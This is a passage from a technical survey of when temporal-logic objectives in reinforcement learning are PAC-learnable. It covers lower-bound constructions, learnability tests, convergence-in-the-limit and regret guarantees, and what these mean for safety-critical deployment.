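Continuing to learn during operation doesn't help the policy here, because the first event that distinguishes the environments is the departure from $g$, which is irreversible. By the time the policy can detect that $a_1$ was the wrong action, the system is permanently in $q$. If $q$ led back to $g$, a policy could switch actions after its first mistake and would reach $h$ with probability 1 in both environments. The proof therefore depends on the mistake being irreversible, as a crash is.

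The two values sum to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. No policy is therefore $\varepsilon$-optimal in both environments when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, and the learner has to find out which environment it is in.

Only samples taken at $g$ help with that, since $h$ and $q$ behave identically in the two environments. Each sample from $g$ leaves with probability $p$. With probability at least $(1-p)^N$, therefore, none of the learner's $N$ samples shows a departure. In that case the data have the same distribution in both environments, and so does the policy that the learner computes from them. Write $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ for the probabilities, in that case, that the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in environment 1 and in environment 2. No policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in both, so $\zeta_1 + \zeta_2 \le 1$ and the smaller of the two is at most 1/2. In the corresponding environment the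 learner fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. A PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most $\delta$, so

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

(Both logarithms are negative when $\delta$ is below 1/2, which is why the inequality turns round.)

With $\delta = 0.05$ and small $p$, the learner needs at least about $2.3/p$ samples, which is 2,300 if $p$ is $10^{-3}$ and 2.3 million if $p$ is $10^{-6}$. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the bound rises to about $20/p$.

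The learner does not know $p$, so it cannot use this bound to decide when to stop. Suppose it stops after a billion samples. If $p$ is $10^{-12}$, the chance that any of them shows a departure is about 0.1 per cent, and the learner fails in one of the two environments with probability at least 0.499. The same happens for any other fixed number of samples if $p$ is small enough. The argument therefore rules out every formula for the number of samples, not only the polynomial ones that the 2021 definition requires.

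For this pair, a learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin is right half the time, so Yang and colleagues' claim that the learner cannot guarantee any nonzero chance of success is slightly too strong. With $m$ actions, only one of which leads to $h$, the same argument limits the learner's guaranteed chance of success to little more than $1/m$.

The example also covers the safety formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg q$. In either environment, a run eventually leaves $g$ with probability 1, so it avoids $q$ forever exactly when it reaches $h$. Every policy therefore has the same value for $\mathsf{G}\,\neg q$ as for $\mathsf{F}\,h$, and the same bound on $N$ applies.

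### From one formula to all the others

Yang and colleagues extend the bound to every non-finitary formula by showing that each one has the same weakness as $\mathsf{F}\,h$. A run can stay in a loop for any length of time, then take an exit that changes whether the run satisfies the formula.

They work with words, which are sequences of labels. Consider an infinite word that starts with a finite stretch $w_a$ and then repeats another finite stretch $w_b$ for ever. Suppose the formula accepts this word. The word is *uncommittable* if there are also finite stretches $w_c$ and $w_d$ such that the formula rejects

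$$w_a\, \underbrace{w_b \cdots w_b}_{i \text{ times}}\, w_c\, w_d\, w_d\, w_d \cdots \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

In other words, no number of turns round the loop commits the run to satisfying the formula. The definition also works with "accepts" and "rejects" swapped, for loops that violate the formula but can still lead to success. The formulas from earlier all have such words:

| Formula | Loop | Verdict if the loop never ends | Exit |
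|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ | The pole stays up | Satisfied | The pole falls |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ | The car stays short of the goal | Violated | The car reaches the goal |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ | The pendulum stays up | Satisfied | The pendulum drops and stays down |
| $\mathsf{F}\,g \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg o$ | The robot has visited the target and keeps clear of obstacles | Satisfied | The robot touches an obstacle |

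The pair of environments can be rebuilt around any uncommittable word. A chain of states labelled with $w_a$ and then $w_b$ replaces $g$. After each pass through $w_b$, the system repeats $w_b$ with probability $1-p$ and leaves with probability $p$, and the chosen action determines where it goes when it leaves. If the formula accepts the endless loop, the good region $h$ repeats the labels of $w_b$ forever, and the bad region $q$ has the labels of $w_c$ followed by those of $w_d$ repeated forever. If the formula rejects the endless loop, the two regions swap labels.

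For $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, this produces a pole that stays up while the system waits. After that, the pole stays up forever if the policy chose the right action when the system stopped waiting, and falls otherwise. A run satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ exactly when it enters $h$, so every policy has the same value for $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ as for $\mathsf{F}\,h$. A learner with a PAC guarantee for $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ would therefore have one for $\mathsf{F}\,h$ in this pair, and would need at least $\log(2\delta)/\log(1-p)$ samples.

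The last step is to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Yang and colleagues use the fact that every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton with finitely many states, which accepts or rejects a run according to the states it visits infinitely often. Because the automaton is finite, every run ends up going round cycles, each of which is either accepting or rejecting. If no accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting one, success is certain as soon as the automaton enters an accepting cycle, so the formula is a guarantee formula. Any formula outside the guarantee class therefore has an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one. The path to the accepting cycle gives $w_a$, the cycle itself gives $w_b$, the path from there to the rejecting cycle gives $w_c$, and the rejecting cycle gives $w_d$. Swapping accepting and rejecting in this argument gives an uncommittable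 rejecting word for every formula outside the safety class. A non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of the two classes, so it has an uncommittable word.

This proof shows that every non-finitary formula is at least as hard to learn as reachability. Conversely, Palasamudram and colleagues note that the best satisfaction probability for any LTL formula equals the best probability of reaching a state from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. They conclude that a method for learning reachability would yield one for all of LTL.

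### Why finitary formulas are learnable

To prove the positive half of the theorem, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem. They translate the formula into an automaton that reads the run and reaches an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. This automaton has no loops except at its final states, so the longest path through it gives the horizon $H$. They then add the automaton's state to the environment's state, and give a reward of 1 on first entry to the accepting state and 0 at all other times. A policy's expected total reward then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, and no reward arrives after step $H$.

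That leaves a task with a fixed number of steps, for which algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist. Yang and colleagues use one called ORLC. If the automaton has $n$ states, the number of samples is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{n\,|S|\,|A|\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{n^2\,|S|^2\,|A|\,H^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac1\delta,$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. No transition probability appears in it, so the learner can calculate it in advance.

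In the worst case $n$ is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but "$a$ holds for 100 steps" needs only a counter with about a hundred states. The other factors can be a bigger problem. For a ten-hour flight with 360,000 decisions and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ alone is about $5 \times 10^{32}$, so a formula can pass the test and still be impractical to learn this way.

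### When a tiny change in a probability reverses the answer

Alur and colleagues proved independently, at about the same time, that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety objectives. They attribute this to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if, for every environment and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $\beta > 0$ such that, when all the estimated transition probabilities are within $\beta$ of the true ones, a policy that is optimal for the estimate is $\varepsilon$-optimal in the true environment. Discounted reward is robust.

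Safety objectives cannot be learned from finitely many samples. Alur and colleagues adapt an earlier example in which the policy that always picks $a_1$ stays safe forever with probability 1. For any $\beta > 0$, lowering two probabilities from 1 to $1-\beta$ makes $a_2$ the only optimal choice, even though $a_2$ has value 0 in the original environment.

In one three-state system, taking action $a_1$ from the safe starting state keeps the system there with probability $1-\beta$ and otherwise causes a crash. Action $a_2$ causes a crash with probability $1-\beta$ and otherwise leads to a state that is safe for ever. If $\beta$ is zero, $a_1$ is safe and $a_2$ always causes a crash. If $\beta$ is one in a billion, repeating $a_1$ for ever ends in a crash with probability 1, so the best policy is to take $a_2$ immediately, even though it avoids a crash only one time in a billion. An engineer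 who estimated $\beta$ at one in a billion when it was really zero, and then used the optimal policy for that estimate, would crash the machine on its first step.

In the altered system, even the best policy has a value of only $\beta$, so every policy counts as near-optimal there, including the one that always picks $a_1$. This example therefore does not by itself prove that safety is unlearnable. For the theorem, Alur and colleagues use a different pair of environments, both with an optimal value of 1.

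One can picture their two environments as a machine that starts on its main controller and may switch permanently to a backup. One controller never fails, the other fails with probability $\beta$ at each step, and the environments differ only in which controller is faulty. The machine should never switch if the backup is faulty, and should switch at once if the main controller is. Running forever on the faulty controller ends in failure with probability 1, as explained earlier for any constant hazard rate. So never switching has value 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, although no transition probability differs between them by more than $\beta$. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, no policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in both.

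The learner in this proof outputs a new policy after every step. It guarantees that, with probability at least 0.9, at most $N$ of all the policies it ever outputs fall short of $\varepsilon$-optimal, where $N$ does not depend on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues consider the first $2N+1$ policies and choose $\beta$ so small that, with probability at least 0.9, the learner observes no failure during that time. So with probability at least 0.8, the learner observes no failure and most of these policies are $\varepsilon$-optimal. But until it observes a failure, the learner behaves exactly as it would if neither controller were faulty. In that third environment, most of the first $2N+1$ policies would therefore have to suit a faulty backup with probability at least 0.8, and most would have to suit a faulty main controller with probability at least 0.8. No policy suits both,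 so these two events are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

The theorem of Alur and colleagues is the weaker of the two, because it concerns safety objectives as a class and its proof gives a single unlearnable formula, $\mathsf{G}\,b$. They add that the proof can be adapted to reachability, and that long-run average reward is also unlearnable because it can express safety. This leaves open whether some other non-finitary formula is learnable. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each non-finitary formula separately, so together with the positive half it settles whether each LTL formula is learnable. It also covers learners that can sample from any state, while Alur and colleagues consider only learners limited to resets and steps.

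The two groups also define success differently. Alur and colleagues count the bad policies a learner produces, while Yang and colleagues count the samples it needs before it produces a good one. The difference matters little, because if at most $N$ policies in the whole sequence are bad, a policy picked at random from the first $100N$ is bad with probability at most 1/100.

### A test for objectives outside LTL

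Many objectives are not LTL formulas, and for these Yang and colleagues published a wider test in 2023. It applies to any objective $f$ that assigns a number, within fixed limits, to each run. Such an objective is uniformly continuous if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number of steps $H$ such that, for all runs $w$ and $w'$,

$$w \text{ and } w' \text{ agree on their first } H \text{ steps} \;\Longrightarrow\; |f(w) - f(w')| \le \varepsilon.$$

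Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. To prove this, Yang and colleagues cut each run off after $H$ steps and score it as if it had continued in a standard way, such as repeating one state and action forever. This changes no run's score by more than a chosen tolerance, and it leaves a fixed-length task that ORLC can learn. They set the tolerance at $\varepsilon/2$, but it should be $\varepsilon/3$ because the cut-off can distort the values of both the learned policy and the best policy, and ORLC adds a third error. The conclusion is unaffected.

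The construction treats every possible history of up to $H$ steps as a separate state. With four states, two actions and $H = 100$, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ full-length histories. The 2023 definition of learnability permits this because it requires only a finite bound, but a positive result from the test does not show how many resources learning would require.

The objective $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ gives a run the value 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For any $H$, two runs can agree on their first $H$ steps, after which one reaches the goal on the next step and the other never does. Their values differ by 1, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, no $H$ guarantees that runs agreeing on their first $H$ steps have values within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The objective is therefore not uniformly continuous. If the value were instead $\gamma^k$ for a run that first reaches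 the goal at step $k$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the two values would differ by less than $\gamma^H$, which approaches 0 as $H$ grows.

For LTL formulas, the continuity test gives the same answer as the theorem on finitary formulas. A formula's value on a run is 0 or 1, so two values that differ by less than 1 are equal. Uniform continuity then means that, for some $H$, all runs with the same first $H$ steps have the same value, which is the definition of finitary.

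In practice it is often easier to check whether an objective is computable. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and, for any required accuracy, output the objective's value to within that accuracy after a finite time. The program has read only finitely many steps when it stops, so the rest of the run can't change the value much. Computable objectives are therefore uniformly continuous. A learner can find $H$ automatically by running the program on all stretches of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it reaches a length at which the program never needs more input. Yang and colleagues conclude that computable objectives are PAC-learnable with bounds on both computing time and samples, and they apply this result to several discounted substitutes for LTL.

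An objective that fails the continuity test may still be learnable. Yang and colleagues give an example in which runs are sequences of two labels, $a$ and $b$. The objective gives the value 0 to the run $abaabaaab\ldots$, whose blocks of $a$ keep getting longer, and the value 1 to every other run. It is not continuous, because another run can match this one for any number of steps before differing. Yang and colleagues argue that every policy produces this run with probability zero, so all policies are optimal. That argument overlooks policies that count their steps, which could produce exactly this run in an environment that allows a free choice between $a$ and $b$. The objective is still learnable, because in a finite environment every memoryless policy produces the run with probability zero and is therefore optimal, so a learner can output any of them without taking samples. Yang and colleagues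 know of no objective in use that behaves like this one, and they conjecture that their test covers most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature.

### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 existing algorithms on their two-environment example to see whether the number of samples needed depends on $p$. The algorithms paired five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. They fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and used five values of $p$, spaced geometrically from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 values of $N$ from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the training until they could estimate how often the algorithm produced an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. They also ran experiments in a grid world with traps, where the objective was to reach a goal.

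For each $p$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as $N$ grew, and smaller values of $p$ required more samples to reach 0.9. The other algorithms and the grid world gave similar results. The experiments don't show any algorithm failing permanently, because Yang and colleagues had chosen settings under which all of them converged within 100,000 steps, and a $p$ of 0.001 is not very small. The curves do illustrate that someone who does not know $p$ cannot tell which curve applies or how far along it the training has progressed.

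The paper describes the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 as growing "exponentially" as $p$ decreases. This is easy to misread, because the values of $p$ themselves shrink geometrically, by a factor of about 3.2 each time. For a success rate of 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the theoretical minimum is:

| $p$ | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.032 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
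| 0.0032 | 509 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |

The minimum number of samples in each row is about 3.2 times that in the row before, so it grows exponentially with the number of rows. As a function of $p$, it grows only like $1/p$, so an event ten times rarer requires about ten times as many samples. The lower bound does not imply an exponential dependence on $1/p$, which would be far worse.

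## What the negative result rules out and which guarantees survive it

The theorem on non-finitary formulas limits what anyone can promise about a learned policy before sampling begins, but it does not imply that the policy will be poor. One weaker guarantee survives because it has the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" in the opposite order from the guarantee the theorem rules out.

### For every sample size, some environment

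Take a formula that is not finitary, a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and sets of states and actions large enough for the two-environment construction. A PAC guarantee would need one number of samples $N$ that is enough in every environment $M$:

$$\exists N\;\forall M:\quad \Pr\big(\text{the policy learned from } N \text{ samples is } \varepsilon\text{-optimal in } M\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Yang and colleagues proved that for every learner the opposite holds:

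$$\forall N\;\exists M:\quad \Pr\big(\text{the policy learned from } N \text{ samples is } \varepsilon\text{-optimal in } M\big)< 1-\delta.$$

The theorem implies that for each sample size there is an environment in which the learner fails too often, and a larger sample size may require a different environment. It does not imply the much worse result that the learner fails too often in a single environment at every sample size ($\exists M\,\forall N$), and for some algorithms that result is false.

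In the pair of environments from the proof, suppose the probability $p$ of leaving the waiting state is one in a million. After two million samples, the learner still has a 14 per cent chance of having seen no departure. After 20 million, that chance is about two in a billion, and a typical learner has seen about twenty departures and can easily pick the right action. To make the learner likely to fail at that sample size, we would need a new pair of environments with a smaller $p$.

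With 20 million samples, the learner would almost certainly find an optimal policy, but only someone who knew $p$ could have predicted this before sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore write that after any finite sample, the learned policy "need not perform near-optimally", which leaves open that it may be excellent.

### Traffic control, robots and vehicles

Yang and colleagues call this consequence "unacceptable" in applications that need strong guarantees. Their closing section uses the milder "undesirable" and gives traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles as examples. The conclusion holds for an engineer who has only samples, wants near-optimal behaviour for an objective with no time limit, and needs the guarantee in advance. Real projects rarely meet all of these conditions.

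An engineer usually knows more than the list of states and actions. The proof relies on environments in which $p$ is arbitrarily small, and knowledge of a vehicle's physics may rule out many of them. To avoid the negative result, though, that knowledge must rule out environments with rare, irreversible events, which are the hardest to exclude. For example, a designer can calculate a car's braking distance on ice, but not the chance that a child runs out from behind a parked van.

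Missions also end, so suppose the policy only has to avoid the bad state for $H$ steps. Let $D = 1-(1-p)^H$ be the probability that the system leaves the waiting state in that time. Any policy's failure probabilities in the two environments add up to $D$. If $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, every policy is near-optimal in both, so extremely small values of $p$ no longer matter.

The worst case is a $D$ just above $2\varepsilon$, where no policy suits both environments and departures are as rare as possible. For a ten-hour flight with 360,000 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, $p$ is then about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs at least $4 \times 10^{13}$ samples, which would take 130,000 years to collect at ten a second. A simulator running a million steps a second would need about 16 months, but its results would hold only for the simulator. A time limit therefore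 makes a finite-sample guarantee possible, but flight tests could not practically collect enough samples for it.

Replacing near-optimality with a fixed limit on failures does not help by itself when the objective has no end date. In both environments the best policy never enters the bad state, so it meets any limit. Yet no learner can guarantee that it will meet a limit below 1/2 whenever some policy can, because that guarantee would fail on this pair of environments. An approval process has more freedom than a learner because it can test a finished policy and reject it.

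Yang and colleagues list four ways to recover a useful guarantee: choose a finitary objective, accept whatever accuracy the data support, use knowledge of the environment, or give the temporal operators a less demanding meaning. Another option is asymptotic convergence, which keeps the objective and assumes nothing about the probabilities. Every environment then has some number of samples after which the learner succeeds, but nobody can calculate that number beforehand.

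### Convergence through average reward

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that there is an algorithm that converges in this way for all LTL objectives, a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

Their method turns the formula into rewards $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ and judges a policy by its long-run average reward,

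$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

Ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current transition, are not enough. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays on the road forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because one visit has no effect on an infinite average. The reward therefore has to depend on the past. Le and colleagues use a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads each transition and outputs a reward. In the petrol station example, it counts visits and gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is exactly one.

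For a general formula, the machine has to identify loops that satisfy the formula if the system stays in them forever. Whether the system can stay in a loop depends on which transitions are possible, and these are unknown in advance. The machine therefore records every transition seen so far and gives a reward of 1 per step while the system follows a loop that appears to satisfy the formula, based on that record. If an unrecorded transition later leads out of the loop, the machine adds it to the record and reclassifies the loop if necessary. A policy that repeats a loop forever will, with probability 1, eventually reveal every possible transition out of it. The machine therefore gives incorrect rewards for only a finite time, which does not affect the long-run average. The drawback is that the machine needs a state for every possible record, and the number of records is exponential in the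 number of transitions.

The remaining step is to maximize the average reward. In round $k$, the algorithm runs a PAC learner for discounted reward with discount factor $1-1/k$, error tolerance $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$. A policy whose average reward is $g$ below the best has a discounted total roughly $gk$ below the best. This loss grows with $k$ while the error tolerance shrinks, so from some round on, every successful run returns a policy with the best possible average. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail. After some round, the algorithm therefore produces only exactly optimal policies.

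### Smaller and smaller guesses

Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar result for reachability without rewards. They start from PAC algorithms for a learner that knows $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero transition probability. Their algorithm instead guesses $p_{\min}$. In stage $k$, it sets the guess $p_k$, the accuracy $\varepsilon_k$ and the failure probability $\delta_k$ all to $1/2^k$.

Within a stage, the algorithm simulates the system many times and estimates the transition probabilities. The guess $p_k$ matters when the system seems to be stuck in a loop, because an exit with probability at least $p_k$ goes unseen in $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-p_k)^n$. After enough tries, the algorithm treats the loop as permanent and gives it the value 0 if it doesn't contain the goal. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching the goal and extracts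 a deterministic, memoryless policy.

The proof that only optimal policies appear after some finite stage has three steps:

1. At some stage the guess $p_k$ drops to the true $p_{\min}$ or below. From then on the algorithm's assumption is correct, and with enough simulations each stage outputs an $\varepsilon_k$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta_k$.
2. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so there is a gap $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ between the best value and the next best. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than this gap, every $\varepsilon_k$-optimal policy of this kind is exactly optimal.
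3. The failure probabilities $1/2^k$ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

In the four-state example from earlier, $a_1$ reaches the goal half the time, while $a_2$ leads to a waiting state from which every try succeeds with a small probability $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, the algorithm's guess at the smallest transition probability first falls below $p$ at stage 20, where it is 1/1,048,576. At stage 10 the algorithm still uses a lower bound of about one in a thousand on transition probabilities. If several thousand tries produce no exit from the waiting state, it classifies the state as a dead end and chooses $a_1$, which has value 1/2, although $a_2$ has value 1.

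Le and colleagues' theorem already gives a round after which every policy is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues understate this result when they say it proves only that values approach the optimum, and they call their own guarantee stronger on that basis. Their analysis does add an explanation of when the policies become optimal, in terms of $p_{\min}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$.

### Why the algorithm cannot announce success

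Both of these quantities are unknown to the learner. At every stage, the true $p_{\min}$ may be smaller than the current guess. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower limit on the gap for environments with rational probabilities,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{diff}} \ge (2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|},$$

where $D$ is now the largest common denominator that the probabilities of any one state and action require. This does not give a usable stopping time. In the four-state example $D$ is a million, so the formula gives about $10^{-103}$, although the real gap is 1/2. A learner that relied on the formula would wait until stage 343, when stage 20 is enough, and it would have to know $D$ to do even that.

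No rule can solve the problem in general. Suppose that in every environment a learner eventually announced that its current policy was $\varepsilon$-optimal, and that the announcement was nearly always true. If both actions always stay in the waiting state, the good state is unreachable and every policy is optimal. The learner must still make its announcement, say within $N$ samples with probability 0.99. In the earlier pair of environments, we can choose $p$ so small that $N$ samples show no departure from the waiting state with probability 0.99. The learner then behaves exactly as it did when no exit existed. No policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in both environments, so in at least one of them the announcement is false with probability 0.49 or more.

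The negative result still allows a rule under which the learner may never announce a policy. No policy can have a value above 1, so if a policy reaches the goal in nearly all of a large number of test runs, the learner has good grounds to announce that it is near-optimal. If the goal is unreachable, no policy passes this test and the learner never makes an announcement.

An algorithm that always stops must therefore get the missing information from somewhere. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, prove that their method terminates at an optimal policy after finitely many rounds of improvement. Each round begins by identifying the states that cannot reach the goal, which the method takes to be those whose estimated discounted value is at or below a threshold. The proof requires this threshold to be smaller than every true nonzero value, but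 the user does not know these values. In the four-state example with a discount factor of 0.99, the waiting state has a discounted value of about 0.0001, so a threshold of 0.001 would make the algorithm treat that state as unable to reach the goal and stop at the wrong policy. The proof also assumes that the estimates within each round have converged, which takes infinitely many visits to each state, so even a finite number of rounds requires infinitely many samples.

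### What the benchmarks measured

Palasamudram and colleagues tested their algorithm on nine standard models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with ten trials on each and a limit of 36 hours. In the median case, the policies settled at or within 0.01 of the known optimum at stage 2, and in the slowest case at stage 7. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million. On the largest model, which has 27,766 states, the algorithm found an optimal policy after seeing 3.9 per cent of them.

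The researchers could recognize these successes because they already knew the right answers. At stage 2, the algorithm's parameters guarantee only a value within 0.25 of the best, with probability 0.75, and only if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.25. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the policies were optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds only began to converge at around stage 16.

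The tests also fell far short of the number of simulations that the theory requires, which the paper describes as "astronomically large". The proof allows for a transition that occurs in a single simulation with a probability of only $(\mu p_k/|A|)^{|S|}$, where $\mu$ is the rate of random exploration. Even with $\mu = 1$, this comes to once in $2 \times 10^{25}$ simulations for the four-state example at stage 20, and the algorithm must sample the transition many times. The implementation also used a shortcut for detecting loops and a heuristic rule for stopping. The results are evidence that the approach can work on these models, but the theorem does not cover the program that produced them.

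Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, reran the same program and measured the error in its estimate of the best value, taken as the midpoint of its two bounds. Within 36 hours, the error fell below 0.01 and stayed there on only two of the nine models. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned the policies, but on the other seven models a user could not have told from the program's output how good the policy was.

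Chang and Bansal also present a simpler learner, which stores one number for each state-action pair and builds no model of the environment. They prove that its policies, too, are exactly optimal from some finite time on, provided no policy can keep the system running for ever. In their tests the value error fell below 0.01 on all nine models, and on six of them within 215 samples. Those six results are weak evidence of accuracy, because the best value was 1 in each model and the learner overwrites its estimate with 1 along the whole path on its first success. It would do the same if the true value were 0.6. On a seventh model, Zeroconf, the best value is 0.00002 (Palasamudram and colleagues rounded it to 0), so the initial estimate of 0 was already within 0.01. The remaining two models took about ten thousand and ten million samples.

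### Regret

A learner that improves while it operates also causes failures along the way, and regret is a measure of their cost. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide learning into episodes and let the learner use a policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. The regret after $K$ episodes is the total shortfall from the best policy:

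$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big).$$

They call an algorithm regret-free if $R(K)/K$ tends to 0, even if the regret $R(K)$ itself is not zero. They prove that, with high probability, their own algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode then falls like $1/\sqrt K$, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

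The core of the algorithm handles objectives of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states until then". Before each episode, it finds the environments consistent with the data so far, picks the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it. The policy does well if this optimism is justified, and otherwise the episode tends to produce data that correct the mistake. When the system enters a bad state, the learner resets it and continues the same episode.

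An episode could go on for ever if the chosen policy never reached the goal, so each one has a deadline. The deadline for episode $k$ is the shortest time after which, in the optimistic model, the chance of not yet having reached the goal is at most $1/\sqrt k$. The analysis assigns every episode that misses its deadline the maximum regret of 1. If the model were accurate, the expected number of such episodes would be at most

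$$1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt K}\le 2\sqrt K.$$

Model errors add more late episodes, but their number also grows only in proportion to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The deadlines grow only logarithmically with $K$, so longer episodes do not worsen the rate.

The algorithm needs a positive lower bound on $p_{\min}$ as an input. For a general LTL formula, it must first determine which transitions exist, and it can rule out an unseen transition only with a bound on how rare a transition can be. Majumdar and colleagues also use $p_{\min}$ to bound the deadlines.

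Calculating bounds on both the regret and the episode length requires some knowledge of the environment. Otherwise, a learner could pick one of its first $K$ policies at random and guarantee an expected shortfall of at most $R(K)/K$. With $K$ large enough, this would be a PAC guarantee, which the theorem excludes. Knowing $p_{\min}$ is enough to make PAC guarantees possible too.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the core algorithm on a grid with 17 states and four actions, where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and hitting a wall is final. They assumed the learner already knew which transitions exist. Average regret over ten runs dropped sharply within the first few episodes. The proven bound is much looser. With $\delta = 0.1$, as in the tests, and every deadline at its minimum of two steps, its leading term alone stays above 0.1 per episode for the first three billion episodes.

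### Limits, averages and the decision to deploy

The two groups disagree about which guarantee is more useful. Majumdar and colleagues object that guarantees in the limit "give no insight into the transient performance during the learning phase". Palasamudram and colleagues reply that regret guarantees are "significantly weaker", because they permit infinitely many non-optimal policies.

Both objections are correct. An algorithm that produced worthless policies for its first trillion stages and optimal ones after that would satisfy the guarantee in the limit. An algorithm whose policy was worthless in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and optimal in all others, would have a regret of about $\sqrt K$ after $K$ episodes. After a million episodes, its average shortfall would be only 0.001, but it would have used a thousand worthless policies and would continue to use more.

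But neither guarantee is simply weaker than the other. A regret bound limits the damage up to a given episode, while a convergence guarantee covers everything after an unknown time. They also cover different policies. Chang and Bansal point out that their guarantee applies to the policy read off from the learner's estimates. The learner itself keeps exploring with random actions at a fixed rate, so its behaviour never becomes optimal. Regret, as Majumdar and colleagues define it, is measured on the policies the learner actually uses.

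| Guarantee | What it covers | What is unknown on the day of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | The policy produced after $N$ samples | Whether this training run was one of the unlucky fraction $\delta$ |
| Convergence in the limit | Every policy after some finite stage | Whether that stage has come |
| Regret bound | The average of the first $K$ policies | How good the latest policy is |

Convergence in the limit gives no number to put in a safety case for a policy that must be approved today. It does help when choosing an algorithm, because an algorithm without it may settle on a bad policy however long it trains. Xuan and Wang give an example with two actions: one reaches the goal half the time, and the other stays put. Without discounting, the equations the learner tries to solve also hold if staying put has a value of 1. A learner that settles on this solution stays put and never reaches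 the goal.

A regret bound is most useful to an operator whose machine keeps learning while in use and whose failures do little harm and can be reversed. If a failure means that a warehouse robot drops a box, the bound limits how many more boxes it is likely to drop than the best policy would. The bound is less useful for deciding when to stop training. Majumdar and colleagues suggest stopping once the average regret is small enough, but a small average doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. Picking one of the past policies at random is safer, because if the average shortfall is 0.001, at most one policy in a hundred falls short by more than 0.1. This is still far too loose for aircraft. An average shortfall of $10^{-8}$ would take around $10^{16}$ episodes even if $R(K)$ were no larger than $\sqrt K$.

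Chang and Bansal write that an asymptotic guarantee is close to the best one can hope for with such specifications. That is fair if the original objective must be kept and nothing is known about the probabilities, but a project that needs a finite-sample guarantee can change the objective or bring in some knowledge of the probabilities.

### What the positive theorems assume

All of these positive results are for finite environments. An aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rotation take twelve continuous variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives $10^{24}$ states. The division also introduces errors, because what happens next depends on where within an interval the aircraft is. The proofs also do not carry over directly to continuous states. When the next state varies continuously, each exact state usually has probability zero, so there is no smallest nonzero transition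 probability to guess. When policies can vary continuously, there may be no gap between the best value and the next best, so the argument for exact optimality after a finite stage fails.

The theorems also assume that the learner always sees the true state. Le and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, along with the restriction to finite sets of states and actions. A car's cameras and radar provide only partial and noisy information, and two situations that produce the same sensor readings may require different actions.

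Resets are another idealization. In Majumdar and colleagues' episodes, the learner can return a simulated vehicle to the start after every crash, but on a real road the crash is the outcome that the guarantee was supposed to limit.

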